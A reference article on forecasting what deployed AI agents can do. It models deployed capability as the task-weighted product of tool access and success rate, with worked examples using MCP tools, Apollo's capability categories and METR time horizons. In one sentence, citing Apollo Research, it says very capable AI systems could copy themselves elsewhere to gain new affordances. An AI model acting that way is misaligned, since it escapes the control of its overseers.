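# Forecasting what deployed AI agents can do from trends in models and trends in tools

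## What the forecast is meant to predict

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model works through a task in steps. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result becomes input for the model's next choice. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents. How much of a job agents can do depends on how good their models are and on which mailboxes, databases, payment systems and websites the agents can access and change. Model quality and access follow separate trends, so a forecast of what deployed agents can do needs both.

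When a person pastes a supplier's complaint about an unpaid invoice into a chat window, a model drafts a polite reply and does nothing more. If a finance office runs the same model with an account that can read the shared mailbox, edit supplier records and release payments, the model can respond to that complaint by finding the invoice, correcting the bank details that held it up, paying the supplier and sending the reply.

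Both settings use the same model, meaning the trained system itself. They differ in the scaffold, the software around the model that runs its steps, manages its memory and passes its requests to other programs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, calls the part that runs the loop a "harness" and keeps "scaffold" for the added tools and memory. This section uses "scaffold" for both because forecasting doesn't need the distinction. The office scaffold gives the model tools, which are functions it can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. The office also supplies a login and the authority to spend money. Both are affordances, meaning resources or opportunities for action that an environment offers a system.

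Competence here means the probability that an agent completes a task, given that it can reach everything the task needs. Access means the share of a defined set of work for which an agent can reach every needed system with sufficient permission. The chat assistant may be just as competent at settling invoices as the office agent, because competence assumes that both can reach the mailbox and the payment system, but it has no access to that work. An agent can also lack access to a task because its permissions are too limited. For example, an account that can view the ledger but not change it gives no access to a task that ends in a correction.

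### How a tool call works

A model cannot send an email, move money or update a record without a tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, explains that the model only produces a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result returns to the conversation.

Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. In its launch announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, Anthropic argued that isolation from data held back even the most sophisticated models, because every new data source needed its own custom connection. An MCP server is a program that offers tools in the protocol's common format, so any compatible scaffold can use them. The specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), gives a small example. The scaffold requests a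 list of tools from a server, which returns one entry, a weather tool, with a description and a note that it needs a location. The scaffold passes this description to the model with the user's question. The model outputs the tool's name and the argument "New York", the scaffold forwards the call, and the server runs its code and returns a line of text giving the weather as 72°F and partly cloudy. The scaffold adds that line to the model's input, and the model can then write the answer. A payment follows the same steps with a different tool, but its consequences are more serious.

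The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's list of tools to vary with the authorisation sent with the request. Two employees using the same model and server may therefore have agents with different access. Access can also change overnight without any change to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a feature that lets an administrator authorise a connection once for a whole organisation, so that employees have it from their first login.

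### What a system could do and what it can do now

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at the safety research organisation Apollo Research, gives the most careful published treatment of this difference. It starts from the effects that an AI system has on the world and traces their causes backwards. Effects come from behaviour, the actions and outputs that the system produces. Behaviour depends on the system's capabilities, the affordances available to it, and its propensities, or tendencies to produce one behaviour rather than another. The causes further back are training, computing power, data and the decisions of developers and institutions. A forecaster can follow the same chain forwards. Better training raises capability, a new connection adds an affordance, and together they make new behaviour possible.

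Sharkey and colleagues divide capabilities by the affordances they assume:

- Absolute capabilities are all the behaviours that a system could show under any hypothetical set of affordances.
- Contextual capabilities are the behaviours it could show right now with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities add whatever the system could do after obtaining further affordances from its present position.

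For a system that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection, browsing is an absolute capability but not a contextual one. Adding two six-digit numbers is an example of a reachable capability. GPT-4 might fail to do it unaided, but with a browser it could find a calculator page and get the sum right. A new affordance expands a system's contextual and reachable capabilities without changing its absolute ones. Sharkey and colleagues therefore treat absolute capability and affordances as independent axes, with a caveat for very capable systems. These are more likely to be targeted for theft and better able to copy themselves elsewhere, so their capability could itself give them new affordances.

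Forecasting can use this vocabulary with some adjustment. Apollo's categories are sets, so a behaviour is either in or out. A forecast of work done needs rates, because an agent that pays the right supplier nine times in ten can't be classed as simply capable or incapable of the job. A list of installed tools can also understate an agent's reachable capabilities, since an agent with a browser can get to systems that nobody connected for it. Propensities matter too. If an agent could release a payment but declines to, the invoice stays unpaid, and a forecast of completed work should count that as a failure.

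*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of public MCP tools, distinguishes three properties of agents that people often conflate. Autonomy is the ability to carry out tasks without outside direction, and it depends on how the system is configured. Voice assistants such as Siri seek the user's input at most steps, while a coding agent can take many steps from one prompt. Goal complexity is the ability to pursue high-level objectives by breaking them down and adapting plans over long periods. It depends on the model, its memory system and how much text it can take in at once. Action space is the set of actions an agent's tools allow it to take in the world. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the Google login, or a code tool with the right access tokens.

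For a forecast, goal complexity relates mainly to competence and action space to access, while autonomy raises the question of how much human help to allow. Competence and access are harder to separate in software than in theory. Stein holds that goal complexity does not depend on an agent's tools, but the developers' documentation indicates that tools affect how well a model works. Anthropic reports that Claude calls certain standard tools more reliably than custom equivalents because training included those exact formats. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide recommends offering a model fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn to improve accuracy. Adding a tool can therefore widen access while slightly lowering competence.

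### Three targets that people confuse

"What agents can do" may mean any of three quantities. Benchmark capability is performance on a fixed set of test tasks, normally with tools that the test's designers supply. Researchers may express it as a score or as a time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability. Deployed capability is the share of a defined set of work that agents could complete to a stated standard with the access they have when deployed. Adoption is the share of work that people give to agents.

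An invented finance office shows how each can change on its own. Of the 1,000 requests it handles each month, 200 need only reading and a drafted reply, and 800 end in a change to the ledger or a payment. A benchmark reproduces this mix in a simulated office with every tool connected. For simplicity, the example assumes that agents succeed equally often in the simulation and in the real office wherever they have access.

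At first, the agent can read mail and write drafts but cannot reach the ledger. Of 1,000 requests, 200 are for drafting, and the agent succeeds on 90% of them. It would succeed on 50% of the other 800 if it could reach the ledger. Its benchmark score is therefore 58%, while its deployed capability is 18%, or 180 requests. Then a new model arrives that would succeed on 80% of the ledger requests but is no better at drafting. Later, an administrator gives the agent permission to edit the ledger, which lets it handle 500 of the 800 requests. The other 300 need payment authority. Finally, the finance manager tells staff to send more requests to the agent.

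| Illustrative stage | Benchmark score | Deployed capability | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58% | 18% | 10% |
| New model | 82% | 18% | 10% |
| Permission to edit the ledger | 82% | 58% | 10% |
| Instruction to staff | 82% | 58% | 40% |

The benchmark score jumped only once, when the office gained nothing. Adoption figures reflected neither the new model nor the new permission. Adoption can even exceed deployed capability, because people can give the agent requests that it then fails.

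Organisations mix these decisions in practice. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups and found two dominant patterns in mid-2026: internal productivity agents, whose output a person or a program can check, and customer-facing agents with a tight scope and strict guardrails. They consider the technical barrier to deployment low and see readiness to govern agents as the limiting factor. A cautious manager who leaves an agent idle lowers only adoption, but one who withholds the refund tool also lowers deployed capability. Usage data can also blur the distinction between access and adoption. The download counts in Stein's study record tool installations, not tool calls, so they are indirect evidence of both.

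### Five choices that make the target definite

Deployed capability can't be measured until someone specifies the work, and the choice of tasks affects the result most. "Office work" could mean the tasks on an occupational list such as O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue, or the requests that actually reach a particular team. The forecaster also has to choose how to weight the tasks. If agents complete hundreds of two-minute queries but fail a handful of week-long reconciliations, they will have done a large share of the tasks but only a small share of the working hours.

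The next choice is which agents the forecast covers. It could cover the best agent that a determined buyer could assemble from the strongest model, a good scaffold and every available connection, or typical agents, limited to the products and permissions that ordinary organisations have in place. According to Stein, an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, Anthropic built a calendar tool into claude.ai in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August. The date when agents could first use a calendar therefore varies by up to eight months, depending on whose agents the forecast covers.

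A success standard specifies what counts as success and how consistently the agent must achieve it. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed across repeated trials. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 73% of the time, if the attempts are independent. The standard should also specify who or what judges success, and whether a correct payment still counts if the agent damaged another record while making it.

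The forecast needs an explicit limit on human help, because allowing none would exclude much of present practice. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed no more than ten steps before a human intervened. Approving a payment is a light form of help, but if a person tells the agent which invoice to pay or finishes the job for it, the result partly reflects that person's competence.

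A forecast's date has to apply to both the model and its permissions. A model released in May might not reach an office until September, and the office might not give it write access until the following spring. A forecast "for 2028" could refer to any of these three dates.

Take the question "Will AI agents be able to do most back-office work by 2028?" Two well-informed people could answer it differently and never discover which of them was right. A version that events can settle is longer:

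> An independent assessor randomly selects 25 British firms whose finance teams have an agent in use on 31 May 2028, then randomly selects 500 of the requests those teams receive in June. Each request goes first to the firm's existing agent, with the permissions it held on 31 May. Staff may approve or refuse individual actions but may not help in any other way. A finance officer from another firm judges each result against a checklist published in advance. What share of the requests, weighted by the time staff normally need for them, will the agents complete on the first attempt?

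The random draw keeps adoption from affecting the result. If staff chose the requests, they would probably give the agent the ones they expected it to handle, which would inflate the success rate. Requests that the agent cannot reach stay in the sample and count as failures, so the figure also reflects access. The question no longer depends on a threshold implied by "most", because forecasters give a probability distribution over the share, and anyone interested in 50% can read off the chance of passing it. One drawback of the wording is that firms that already use agents may be more generous with permissions than firms that do not, so the result would be weak evidence about British firms in general.

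## Writing deployed capability as competence times access

The invented finance office's final 58% is the sum of two products. Each multiplies a kind of work's share of requests by the agent's access to it and by its success rate there: 0.2 × 1 × 0.9 for drafting, and 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.8 for ledger and payment work. For any number of task types, the same calculation is:

> D = Σ (wᵢ × aᵢ × pᵢ)

D is deployed capability and i labels a type of task. For each type, w is its share of the work, a is access to it, and p is the success rate on the tasks that agents can reach. The shares w sum to 1. The formula is this reference's own, not a published result.

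Anthropic has published a closely related measure, "effective AI coverage", which is the percentage of a worker's day that Claude can perform successfully. Anthropic calculates it by adding up Claude's success rates across a job's tasks, weighted by how long each task takes and how often it comes up. Data entry workers have one of the highest scores, although only two of their nine tasks appear in Claude conversations, because Claude does well at the task that fills most of their day. Microbiologists score lower than a count of their tasks would suggest, because Claude covers half of those tasks but not the laboratory work that takes the most time.

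Effective coverage has no separate term for access. A task counts as covered if it appears in conversations with Claude, so a task may be missing because Claude cannot reach the system involved or because nobody has asked Claude to do it. Separating access (a) from competence (p) lets a forecaster change one while holding the other constant.

### Four kinds of work

The figures in this table are invented. Later sections explain how to estimate p from time horizons and how to measure a.

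| Type of task | Share of work (w) | Access (a) | Success given access (p) | Contribution to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software maintenance | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.144 |
| Spreadsheet reports | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.105 |
| Customer account changes | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.036 |
| Supplier portals | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.006 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.291 |

Agents in this workplace could complete about 29% of the work. Almost half of that comes from software maintenance, which is only a fifth of the workplace's work. The main limit also differs between rows. Full access to customer accounts would add 14.4 points to D, while a flawless model with the present access would add 2.4. In software maintenance, a flawless model would add 3.6 points and full access would add 1.6.

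A forecaster who had only averages for the whole workplace would get an answer about four points too low. Average access, weighted by share of work, is 0.41 and average competence is 0.61, so their product is 0.250. The gap of 0.041 is the covariance of access and competence, which measures how far the two are high together and low together. It is positive here because this workplace has tools where models are already good. Each row contributes its distance from average access times its distance from average competence, weighted by w, and the covariance is the sum of these contributions. Software maintenance is 0.49 above average on access and 0.19 above on competence, and supplier portals are 0.31 below on both. Those two rows account for nearly all of the covariance.

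Some evidence suggests that the same holds more widely. Cohere's *Automation’s Early Footprint* (2026), a study by an AI company, matched public MCP tools to the tasks in the O\*NET catalogue. Across 178 occupations, tool coverage had a correlation of 0.54 with older ratings of how far a language model and suitable software could speed up the work. Expert judgements of what AI could do also predicted where developers had built tools, but workers' wishes did not. The invented table has a higher correlation, 0.84. Lowering it to 0.54 while keeping the same spread in each column would reduce the gap from 4.1 points to 2.6. This is only a rough guide to scale, because the study used ratings of potential time savings rather than success rates, and published tools rather than access. It also covered only occupations with enough tools to measure.

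The covariance between competence and access can also be negative. A firm may refuse to let an agent make payments, however well it performs, because a wrong payment does more harm than a badly formatted report. If many firms do this, agents will have the least access to some of the work they are best at.

The same difficulty occurs inside a row. Suppose the spreadsheet reports that agents can already reach are tidy and built from a single database, while the next batch would draw on scattered files, where agents succeed half the time. Raising access from 0.5 to 0.8 would then lower p from 0.7 to 0.625, and the row would contribute 0.150 instead of the 0.168 that a fixed p would give. Splitting the row into finer task types reduces this error but requires more data.

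### Tasks that need several systems

An agent has access to a task only if it can reach every system the task needs. Suppose that a refund involves a mailbox, an order database, a ledger, a payment system and a courier's website, and that an agent can reach each of them for 80% of refunds, independently of the others. It can then reach all five for 0.8⁵, or 33%, of refunds. If it can reach each system for 90% of refunds, it can reach all five for 59%. Raising access to each system by one eighth therefore raises access to the whole task by about four fifths.

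These results depend heavily on the permissions being independent. If one administrator grants all five permissions together or none, access to refunds is 80%. If the gaps fall on different refunds, access could be zero, because five gaps of 20% can cover every refund. Access should be closer to 80% when an organisation grants permissions centrally, but may not be when the systems belong to different departments or companies. A forecaster therefore needs data on which permissions occur together, because separate percentages for each system are consistent with any level of access from 0 to 80%.

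Some of the information a task needs isn't stored in any system. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, asked why people still write their own emails when models write them so well. One of its examples is a message about a possible job, where the model knows neither the recipient's schedule nor whether the recipient wants the job. Connecting a calendar would give the model only the schedule. Another example is a follow-up to a conversation that nobody recorded. In the formula, these are failures of access, and existing connectors might not fix them.

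Economists have long multiplied probabilities in this way. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) considers products that need many tasks, where a mistake in any one can ruin the result. The theory is named after the seals whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, each worker preserves an expected fraction q of the product's full value, mistakes are independent, and the fractions multiply. Small differences in q therefore produce large differences in output. Kremer also assumed that quantity cannot replace quality, so a restaurant cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

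*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its theory, an AI system can carry out a run of consecutive steps while a person checks only the final output. If steps fail independently, the probability that the run succeeds is the product of the steps' success probabilities. A failed run is repeated until it works, so the expected checking time is the time for one check divided by that probability. A run that succeeds 33% of the time takes about three attempts on average.

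Although a and p enter the product in the same way, they need separate terms because retrying can make up for a low success rate but not for a lack of permission to enter a system. If a reliable check exists and attempts are independent, three attempts at a success rate of 0.6 give a 94% chance of at least one success. In the invented workplace, three attempts per task could raise the contribution of customer account changes from 0.036 to 0.056 at most, because 80% of those tasks would remain out of reach. Retrying is also a poor option where a failed attempt does damage, such as paying the wrong supplier.

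The order of steps also matters, and D leaves it out. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, a task has two steps that are easy for AI and two that are hard. A person needs 8 units of time to do an easy step by hand or 6 to check the AI's work, and AI succeeds on 70% of attempts. When easy and hard steps alternate, delegating one easy step takes 8.6 units on average (6 ÷ 0.7), so the person does everything by hand. When the two easy steps are adjacent, AI can do both before a single check. That takes 12.2 units on average (6 ÷ 0.7²), compared with 16 by hand, so AI does half of the four steps instead of none.

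Demirer and colleagues then looked for this pattern in data on how people use Claude. The steps that AI carried out came in consecutive blocks more often than expected by chance. Among workflows with the same share of steps suitable for AI, AI did less of the work when those steps were more scattered. This evidence concerns adoption, not deployed capability. For O\*NET occupations, a language model supplied the order of the tasks, although the results also held in business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

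### Two routes to the same task

With several required systems, each gap makes matters worse. With several alternative routes, one route can cover for another. Suppose that a connector, meaning a tool built for one particular service, covers 30% of tasks and gives a success rate of 0.9. A browser covers 80% of the remaining tasks, where the agent succeeds 60% of the time. The total is:

> 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.606

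Doubling the connector's coverage to 60% raises the total to 0.732, a gain of 12.6 points. If the model improves until it succeeds on 85% of browser tasks, the total before any new connectors is 0.746, and doubling coverage adds only 6.6 points. Better models can therefore make connectors less valuable, because each task that moves to the connector gains 0.9 but loses what the browser would have achieved, which has risen from 0.48 to 0.68.

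In this example, doubling the connectors' coverage only raises the share of tasks that agents can reach by some route from 86% to 92%. Most of the gain in D comes from p, which rises from 0.70 to 0.80 because more tasks go through the more reliable route. A forecaster who counted only connectors as access would start from 30% and expect doubling their coverage to double D.

Several experiments have compared routes this way. In *MCPWorld* (2025), a test environment for agents that operate computers, agents succeeded on 70.65% of tasks through the graphical interface alone, 53.23% through MCP tools alone and 75.12% with both. Adding MCP tools to the graphical interface therefore raised success by less than five points. But as tasks became more complex, success fell most with the graphical interface alone, by 54.85% compared with 23.01% for MCP tools alone, so an average over all tasks probably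 understates how much such connectors help with long ones.

More recent work suggests that the difference between routes is shrinking. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) compared graphical interfaces with text-based programming interfaces on tasks from four competitions, keeping the model, inputs and available operations the same. The two were within four points of each other, and the graphical interface did better in two of the four competitions. The paper also cites other studies in which the gap narrowed across generations of Claude. If this continues, a forecast will depend less on the number of connectors and more on whether agents have permission to use an ordinary login. But all these tests gave the agents accounts on every system, so they measure only how well each route works when it is open, and a firm can close both.

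The calculation assumes that an agent takes the better route whenever one exists, but agents often don't. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), which added MCP tools to a set of desktop tasks, reports that the tools raised accuracy and reduced the number of steps for most models. But *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) starts from that benchmark's finding that even strong models called tools on only 36.3% of tasks, and it cites other work in which simply adding MCP tools could make a graphical agent worse. *MCPWorld* likewise found lower success on tasks of five to ten steps after adding MCP support, possibly because the tools' long descriptions led to mistakes. A new tool can raise *a* while lowering *p*, so a forecast that adds tools but holds *p* fixed may be too high.

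### Work left unfinished

An agent might find an invoice, correct the bank details and draft a reply, but be unable to release the payment. It has completed three of the four steps, which would score 75% with partial credit, but the task counts as zero in D.

A value of 0.95 for Kremer's q can describe either a worker who performs the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product otherwise, or one who always produces something worth 95% of the full value. The expected value is the same, but the share of tasks completed to a demanding standard is 95% for the first worker and may be zero for the second, so p has to be calculated from complete successes rather than average quality scores.

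The percentage of key steps an agent passes can be higher or lower than the percentage of tasks it completes, so a forecaster can't convert one into the other with a fixed discount. With MCP tools alone, agents in *MCPWorld* passed 59.78% of key steps but completed only 53.23% of tasks. With both MCP tools and the GUI, they passed 69.63% of key steps and completed 75.12% of tasks.

Partial work is useful when a person can easily finish it. A correct payment that needs only one click to approve saves most of the labour, but a half-migrated database may be worse than an untouched one. The simplest way to count useful partial work is to list "prepare the payment for approval" as a separate task type with its own w, a and p, provided that the office wants payments prepared this way. Giving partial credit to all unfinished work would count abandoned repairs along with useful drafts.

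### Weakest links and substitutes

Multiplying access (a) by competence (p) is one of several ways to combine them. If p is competence across all tasks of a type, including those out of reach, the product assumes that reachable tasks are no easier or harder than the rest. A weakest-link formula, which economists call a Leontief form, takes the smaller of a and p in each row. It is correct if the tasks agents can reach and the tasks they can do overlap as much as possible. With 20% access to customer account changes and 60% competence, the agent could then do every task it can reach. A formula with full substitution might take the average of a and p, so that more of one makes up for less of the other.

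Applied to the same invented workplace, the three give very different results:

| Form | D | Gain if access to account changes rises from 0.2 to 0.4 | Gain if competence on them rises from 0.6 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 29.1% | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Weakest link | 39.0% | 6.0 points | 0 |
| Average | 51.0% | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |

The weakest-link result is higher than the product because it counts only the larger of the two shortages in each row, while the product compounds them. Under the weakest-link rule, a better model achieves nothing where access is the tighter limit. The average fails at the extremes because it would give a perfect model with no login credit for half the work. Treating competence as a substitute for access makes sense only where competence opens a real route to the work, such as through a browser.

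A published index uses a form of the weakest link. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) scores 2,087 work activities from O\*NET by combining a technical capability rating from four language models with a rating of business risk. High risk rules out automation regardless of capability. A cautious manager might act this way, granting no write access however well an agent performs, but the rule is an assumption of the index, so it isn't evidence for the weakest-link form.

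To distinguish the three, researchers could run an older and a newer model on the same random sample of tasks from a workplace, once with narrow permissions and once with wide ones. If wide permissions double access and also double the gain from the newer model, the product fits. If the newer model gains nothing under narrow permissions, access is the weakest link. If it gains most under narrow permissions, competence is substituting for access. The comparisons of graphical and programming interfaces suggest that one route can substitute for another, but they don't test what happens when permission is missing. Until someone runs this experiment, the most defensible version is a product within each row, with joint access for tasks that need several systems and a separate term for each alternative route.

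Adding the rows to get D is a separate choice. It is right for a count of completed work, since a finished report counts whether or not anyone updated the supplier portal. It is wrong for predicting a firm's output if the report is useless without the update. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, argue that indices which add up exposure task by task overstate the displacement of workers when the qualities of tasks multiply together to determine output. When machines take over some tasks, workers can concentrate on the remaining ones, and their income can rise. D is also additive, so a D of 29% doesn't imply that 29% of jobs or wages will disappear.

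Economists who study automation often combine tasks with a formula that has an adjustable elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how easily more of one task can replace less of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write it as:

> Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output and Yᵢ is the output of task i. When σ is below 1, total output can't exceed the output of any one task, even if the output of every other task is unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. They treat machines and people as perfect substitutes within each task, so their theory has substitution within tasks and weak links across them. Similarly, D can include both alternative routes to a system and several required systems in the same task.

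Their evidence includes the share of income that goes to computers in American private business, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even as computing power multiplied. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably have spent a growing share on it as it became cheap. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes the same point with transistors. A desktop computer has 100 million times more of them than people had in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. A similar test could apply to agents. If their work becomes abundant and cheap while its share of spending falls, that would favour weak links between tasks, whereas a rising share would favour substitution.

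The choice of σ can matter more than the success rates. Anthropic estimated from Claude usage data that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth over a decade if σ within occupations is 1. The estimate falls to 0.7 to 0.9 points if σ is 0.5, and rises to 2.2 to 2.6 if σ is 1.5. With σ at 1, allowing for failed tasks lowers the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points.

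### Why growth rates seldom add up

If deployed capability is a pure product, D = a × p, with a single a and a single p, its continuous growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of model competence and access. Adding annual percentages gives a close approximation. For example, rises of 10% and 5% add up to 15%, while the actual combined rise is 15.5%.

When D is a sum over several task types, each row's growth counts in proportion to the row's present contribution to D. Supplier portals contribute 0.006 of 0.291, so doubling access to them raises D by 2%, although average access rises by 5%. Raising access to spreadsheet reports by 10% raises D by 3.6%. The growth rates of a and p add up for the whole workplace only if each rate is the same in every row. If a row has alternative routes, the rates don't add up even within that row, because growth in one route takes tasks from another.

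Jones and Tonetti weight growth similarly when they account for past productivity. From 1950 to 2023, capital's productivity term in American private business fell by 1.0% a year, while labour's rose by 2.3%. Weighted by income shares of 35% and 65%, these give overall growth of about 1.2% a year. The unweighted sum is 1.3%, which is close only by coincidence.

A more serious obstacle is that neither access nor a success rate can exceed 1. If average access started at 0.41 and grew by 40% a year, it would reach 0.57 after one year and 0.80 after two, and would pass 1 during the third. Time horizons and counts of published tools have no such ceiling, so they can grow exponentially for much longer. Their growth rates therefore can't be used in the formula as the growth rates of p and a.

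A common remedy is to assume steady growth in the odds of access, a ÷ (1 − a), rather than in access itself. If the odds double every year from the same starting point, access goes from 0.41 to 0.58, 0.74, 0.85 and 0.92. Its annual growth falls from 42% to 8% even though the odds keep doubling. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's projection of the economic effects of AI, similarly converts effective compute, which can keep growing, into the fraction of labour tasks that AI can automate, which stays between 0 and 1.

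The two methods keep the forecast within its bounds, but they don't determine how quickly agents gain access to the last systems. If the odds of access double every year, the share still out of reach eventually halves about once a year. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) derives a much slower finish for automation in general. In the version of its theory where machines eventually perform every task, the share left to people shrinks as a power of time. If that share were inversely proportional to time, for example, a share of 10% in year 10 would not reach 5% until year 20. Access might follow either path, and early data can fit both even though their forecasts for the final tenth of the work differ by many years.

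## Turning a time-horizon trend into success rates

The success rates in the invented workplace were assumptions. To forecast them instead, we need a measure of model ability that has followed a steady trend and that we can convert into the chance of completing a particular task. The best-known candidate is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced in 2025.

### How METR measures a horizon

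*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data between two formats, after working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast. Software scores every attempt. Time Horizon 1.1, the version that METR released in January 2026, has 228 tasks.

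METR times skilled professionals, paid and with about five years' experience on average, as they do the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that one very slow attempt affects little. Some tasks have no usable human times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, that METR used an expert's estimate instead for 29% of the 228 tasks.

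Each agent then attempts every task several times. The original study used about eight runs per task, and METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 on very short tasks to near 0 on very long ones:

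> logit p = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task, and logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p ÷ (1 − p). The task's length, t, is the time a skilled human needs to complete it, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon in the same unit. The logit falls by the slope β each time the task length doubles. If t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half. Fitting the model means finding the h and β that best match the agent's successes and failures, with less weight on each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

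METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of leading models' horizons against their release dates, and the slope gives the doubling time.

A success rate from the logistic curve is an average over tasks of the same length, and those tasks differ widely. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of just over two hours always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Across the whole dataset, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Retrying therefore helps much less than in the earlier calculation, which assumed independent attempts. If the GPT-5 agent succeeded on half its attempts at the mixed third, three attempts would raise the share of tasks completed from 50% to 62.5%, rather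 than to the 87.5% expected from independent attempts.

### From a horizon to a success rate

Suppose that β is 0.6, an invented value, and a task takes a skilled person one hour. For an agent with a 4-hour horizon, log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 is 2, so the logit is 1.2 and p is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.2)), or 0.77. With an 8-hour horizon, the logit is 1.8 and p is 0.86. Doubling the horizon therefore raises the agent's success rate on one-hour tasks by only nine percentage points.

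The same calculation for other lengths gives these illustrative success rates:

| Length of task | 4-hour horizon | 8-hour horizon | 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 1 hour | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 4 hours | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 16 hours | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Doubling the time horizon adds at most 15 percentage points to any success rate, and adds the most near 50%. If a workload has equal numbers of tasks at the four lengths, the agent completes 60% of them with a 4-hour horizon, 70% with an 8-hour horizon and 79% with a 16-hour horizon. If the tasks are weighted by working hours, the shares fall to 32%, 44% and 58%, because longer tasks then count for more.

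These gains become smaller still when converted to deployed capability. In the invented workplace, customer account changes made up 30% of the work and agents could reach 20% of them. If these changes were all one-hour tasks, doubling the horizon from 4 to 8 hours would add about half a percentage point to D. In a note on the method's limitations, METR also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention takes more labour.

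The invented slope is close to what real data imply. It puts the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time at about a fifth of its 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Workplace records can also supply a rough slope. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones. Tasks in the second group are about twice as long, and the logits of the two rates differ by 0.46, so the slope is about 0.46 per doubling of task length. The March rates, 23% and 13%, give a slope of 0.69.

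A forecaster also has to measure t as METR does, by timing people who are new to the task's setting. When METR tested agents on problems from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the contractors' times predicted the agents' performance better. Suppose an experienced bookkeeper settles a dispute in an hour and the same ratio applies. The task then counts as 5 to 18 hours long, and the success rate of the agent with a 4-hour horizon falls from 0.77 to 0.45 at 5 hours or 0.21 at 18 hours.

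The formula depends only on the ratio of h to t, so an error that inflates both equally cancels out, but an error in h alone changes the predicted success rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) considered a systematic error in METR's human times as large as the typical difference between people, which would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For the one-hour task and the 4-hour horizon, success could then be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.87, a wider range than one doubling of the horizon produces. Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon, but a forecast of success rates needs both.

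### Current horizons and three doubling times

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, lists 50% horizons of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025), 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

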